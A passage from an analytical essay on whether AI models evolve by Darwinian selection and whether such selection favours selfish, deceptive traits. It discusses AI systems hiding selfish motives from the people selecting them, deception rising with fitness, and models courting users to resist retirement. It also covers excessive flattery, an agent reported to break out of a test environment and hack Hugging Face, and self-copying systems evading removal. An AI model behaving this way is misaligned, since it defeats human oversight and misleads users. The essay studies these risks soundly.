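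Boudry and Friederich treat such borrowing as a reason not to count AI evolution as a paradigm case of Darwinian evolution, but they acknowledge that bacteria also often pass genes to bacteria that aren't their offspring. So borrowing alone can't make a population marginal, but it makes it hard to tell which model is the parent of which.

### Careful buyers and deliberate selection

Boudry and Friederich's main argument is that intelligent agents direct AI evolution, and this argument doesn't depend on S. These agents design new variants and choose among them, and Boudry and Friederich think the choice matters more.

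S can be high whether or not anyone directs selection. Breeders direct it in dogs, while a wild moth's colouring helps it survive by camouflaging it, without anyone directing the process. S can also be low in either case. Nobody directs what happens to a skin cell, whereas a government that allowed only domestic AI models would be directing selection by nationality, which isn't in the weights.

The same change can make AI models less marginal on one ground and more marginal on the other. If buyers start to compare models carefully, S rises and the population moves closer to a paradigm case. But selection also becomes more deliberate, which moves the population further from a paradigm case on the dimension that Boudry and Friederich emphasise. If placement decides adoption, S is lower, but fewer people are choosing between models on purpose.

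Most users probably give selection some direction, though without a breeder's plan. Darwin called it "unconscious selection" when people change a breed by favouring certain animals, without intending to change it. In the same way, someone who keeps using the friendlier of two assistants may help make future models friendlier.

Direction also lets a marginal population produce something new, which such populations usually can't do. In nature, an eye evolves through selection of many small improvements, so a population with low S has little prospect of evolving one. Engineers can make large changes because they partly understand what they are building. A marginal Darwinian population of AI models could therefore produce new abilities faster than any paradigm population in biology.

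### The case that selection will strengthen

Hendrycks accepts that people currently do the selecting, but thinks the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that Lewontin's conditions don't distinguish the two, but reply that the difference matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the present arrangement may not last. Their paper *Evolvable AI* appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. According to the abstract published by The Living Library, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Stuff reports that they accept that breeder-like control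 makes catastrophe less likely, but that the risk of escape remains. According to a press release from the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, AI systems could also pass on abilities acquired during use and improve their own designs without waiting for random mutations.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a population in which each AI program designs its successors, and a program's fitness is the amount of computing power people give it. Programs form an endlessly branching tree, because a successor may have little in common with its parent and the process never returns to an earlier design.

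In this model, a lineage that grows more slowly at first can still overtake one with higher immediate fitness. Suppose programs A and B each start with one unit of computing power. A triples its computing power in the first generation, and its lineage then grows by 50% per generation. B stays at one unit in the first generation, but its lineage then doubles every generation. After five generations, A's lineage has $3 \times 1.5^4 \approx 15.2$ units and B's has $2^4 = 16$. Harris calls the long-run growth factor the lineage exponent, which is 1.5 for A and 2 for B. A popular AI model can therefore lose to one that is better at designing successors.

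Fitness doesn't have to rise in the general model. But it approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least a fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy of itself. Real usefulness and deception both increase in a version where both add to fitness. Harris suggests that it may help to allocate computing power according to objective tests instead of human judgement, which is easier to deceive.

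These results assume a very high S. Harris makes fitness a function of the program alone, so two identical programs always get the same computing power. If developers allocated computing power according to revenue, and revenue depended on a deal with a phone maker, the theorems wouldn't apply directly. The model describes a possible future more than the present market. It also leaves out communication between AI systems, so it doesn't cover systems borrowing ideas from each other.

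Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that today's language models have no stake in deceiving anyone once they are in use, because the result doesn't affect their future propagation. GPT-4o is a difficult case for this claim because how it treated people affected how long it stayed in service. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional warmth can lead users to oppose its retirement.

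But one reprieve falls far short of the repeated selection that Hendrycks describes, and the company later retired GPT-4o anyway. The reprieve also doesn't imply that the model was trying to survive. Nor do users reward every kind of flattery. An April 2025 update to the same model caused a backlash because it was too flattering.

### Capable, selfish and safe

Suppose step 3 is wrong, and capability strongly determines which models have successors. Selfishness doesn't automatically spread as a result. Let $w$ be relative fitness, $k$ a model's capability and $z$ its selfishness, meaning how far it pursues its own survival and power against people's wishes. If developers reward capability with strength $b$ and penalise selfishness with strength $c$, the effect of selection on average selfishness is

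$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) = b\,\mathrm{Cov}(k,z) - c\,\mathrm{Var}(z)$$

assuming that nothing else linked to selfishness affects fitness. High S for capability means that $b$ matters a great deal. Selfishness increases only if capable models also tend to be more selfish, and only if that tendency outweighs the penalty.

Hendrycks in effect expects the first term to dominate, while Boudry and Friederich expect developers and regulators to keep $c$ large. Neither side has measured these quantities.

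The penalty works only if people can detect the trait. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, without understanding what happens inside them. Boudry replies that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. Dogs, however, don't know what breeders are looking for. Boudry and Friederich concede that an already selfish AI system that understood the selection criteria could hide its motives, and $c$ would then fall towards zero. They answer that this scenario assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. That is a fair objection to the evolutionary argument, but it would not make a selfish system less dangerous if training had produced it in some other way.

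Low S doesn't make models safe either. If placement decides adoption, $b$ and $c$ are both small in the market, so customers do little to spread or remove dangerous traits. A faulty model could reach a billion people because it was the default, and it would keep most of them if they never reconsidered using it.

Some dangers don't depend on selection between models. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, an essay by Boudry, notes that most arguments about AI catastrophe rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that staying in operation and gaining power help with almost any goal. Boudry considers that argument contested, but low S would not refute it. Commenters on his later post pointed to an incident that didn't require generations of competition between models: an agent system running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face.

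S could also rise sharply if AI systems began to copy themselves without permission. Such a system would have no contract with a phone maker and no advertising, so its spread would depend much more on its own skill at finding computers and avoiding removal. Hendrycks worries about these traits, and we can't infer from a low S in today's market for assistants how strongly selection would favour them in self-copying systems. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want humans to keep complete control over how AI systems reproduce, and they propose banning the release of self-replicating agents. Boudry supports the ban, though he disagrees with them about how close the danger is.
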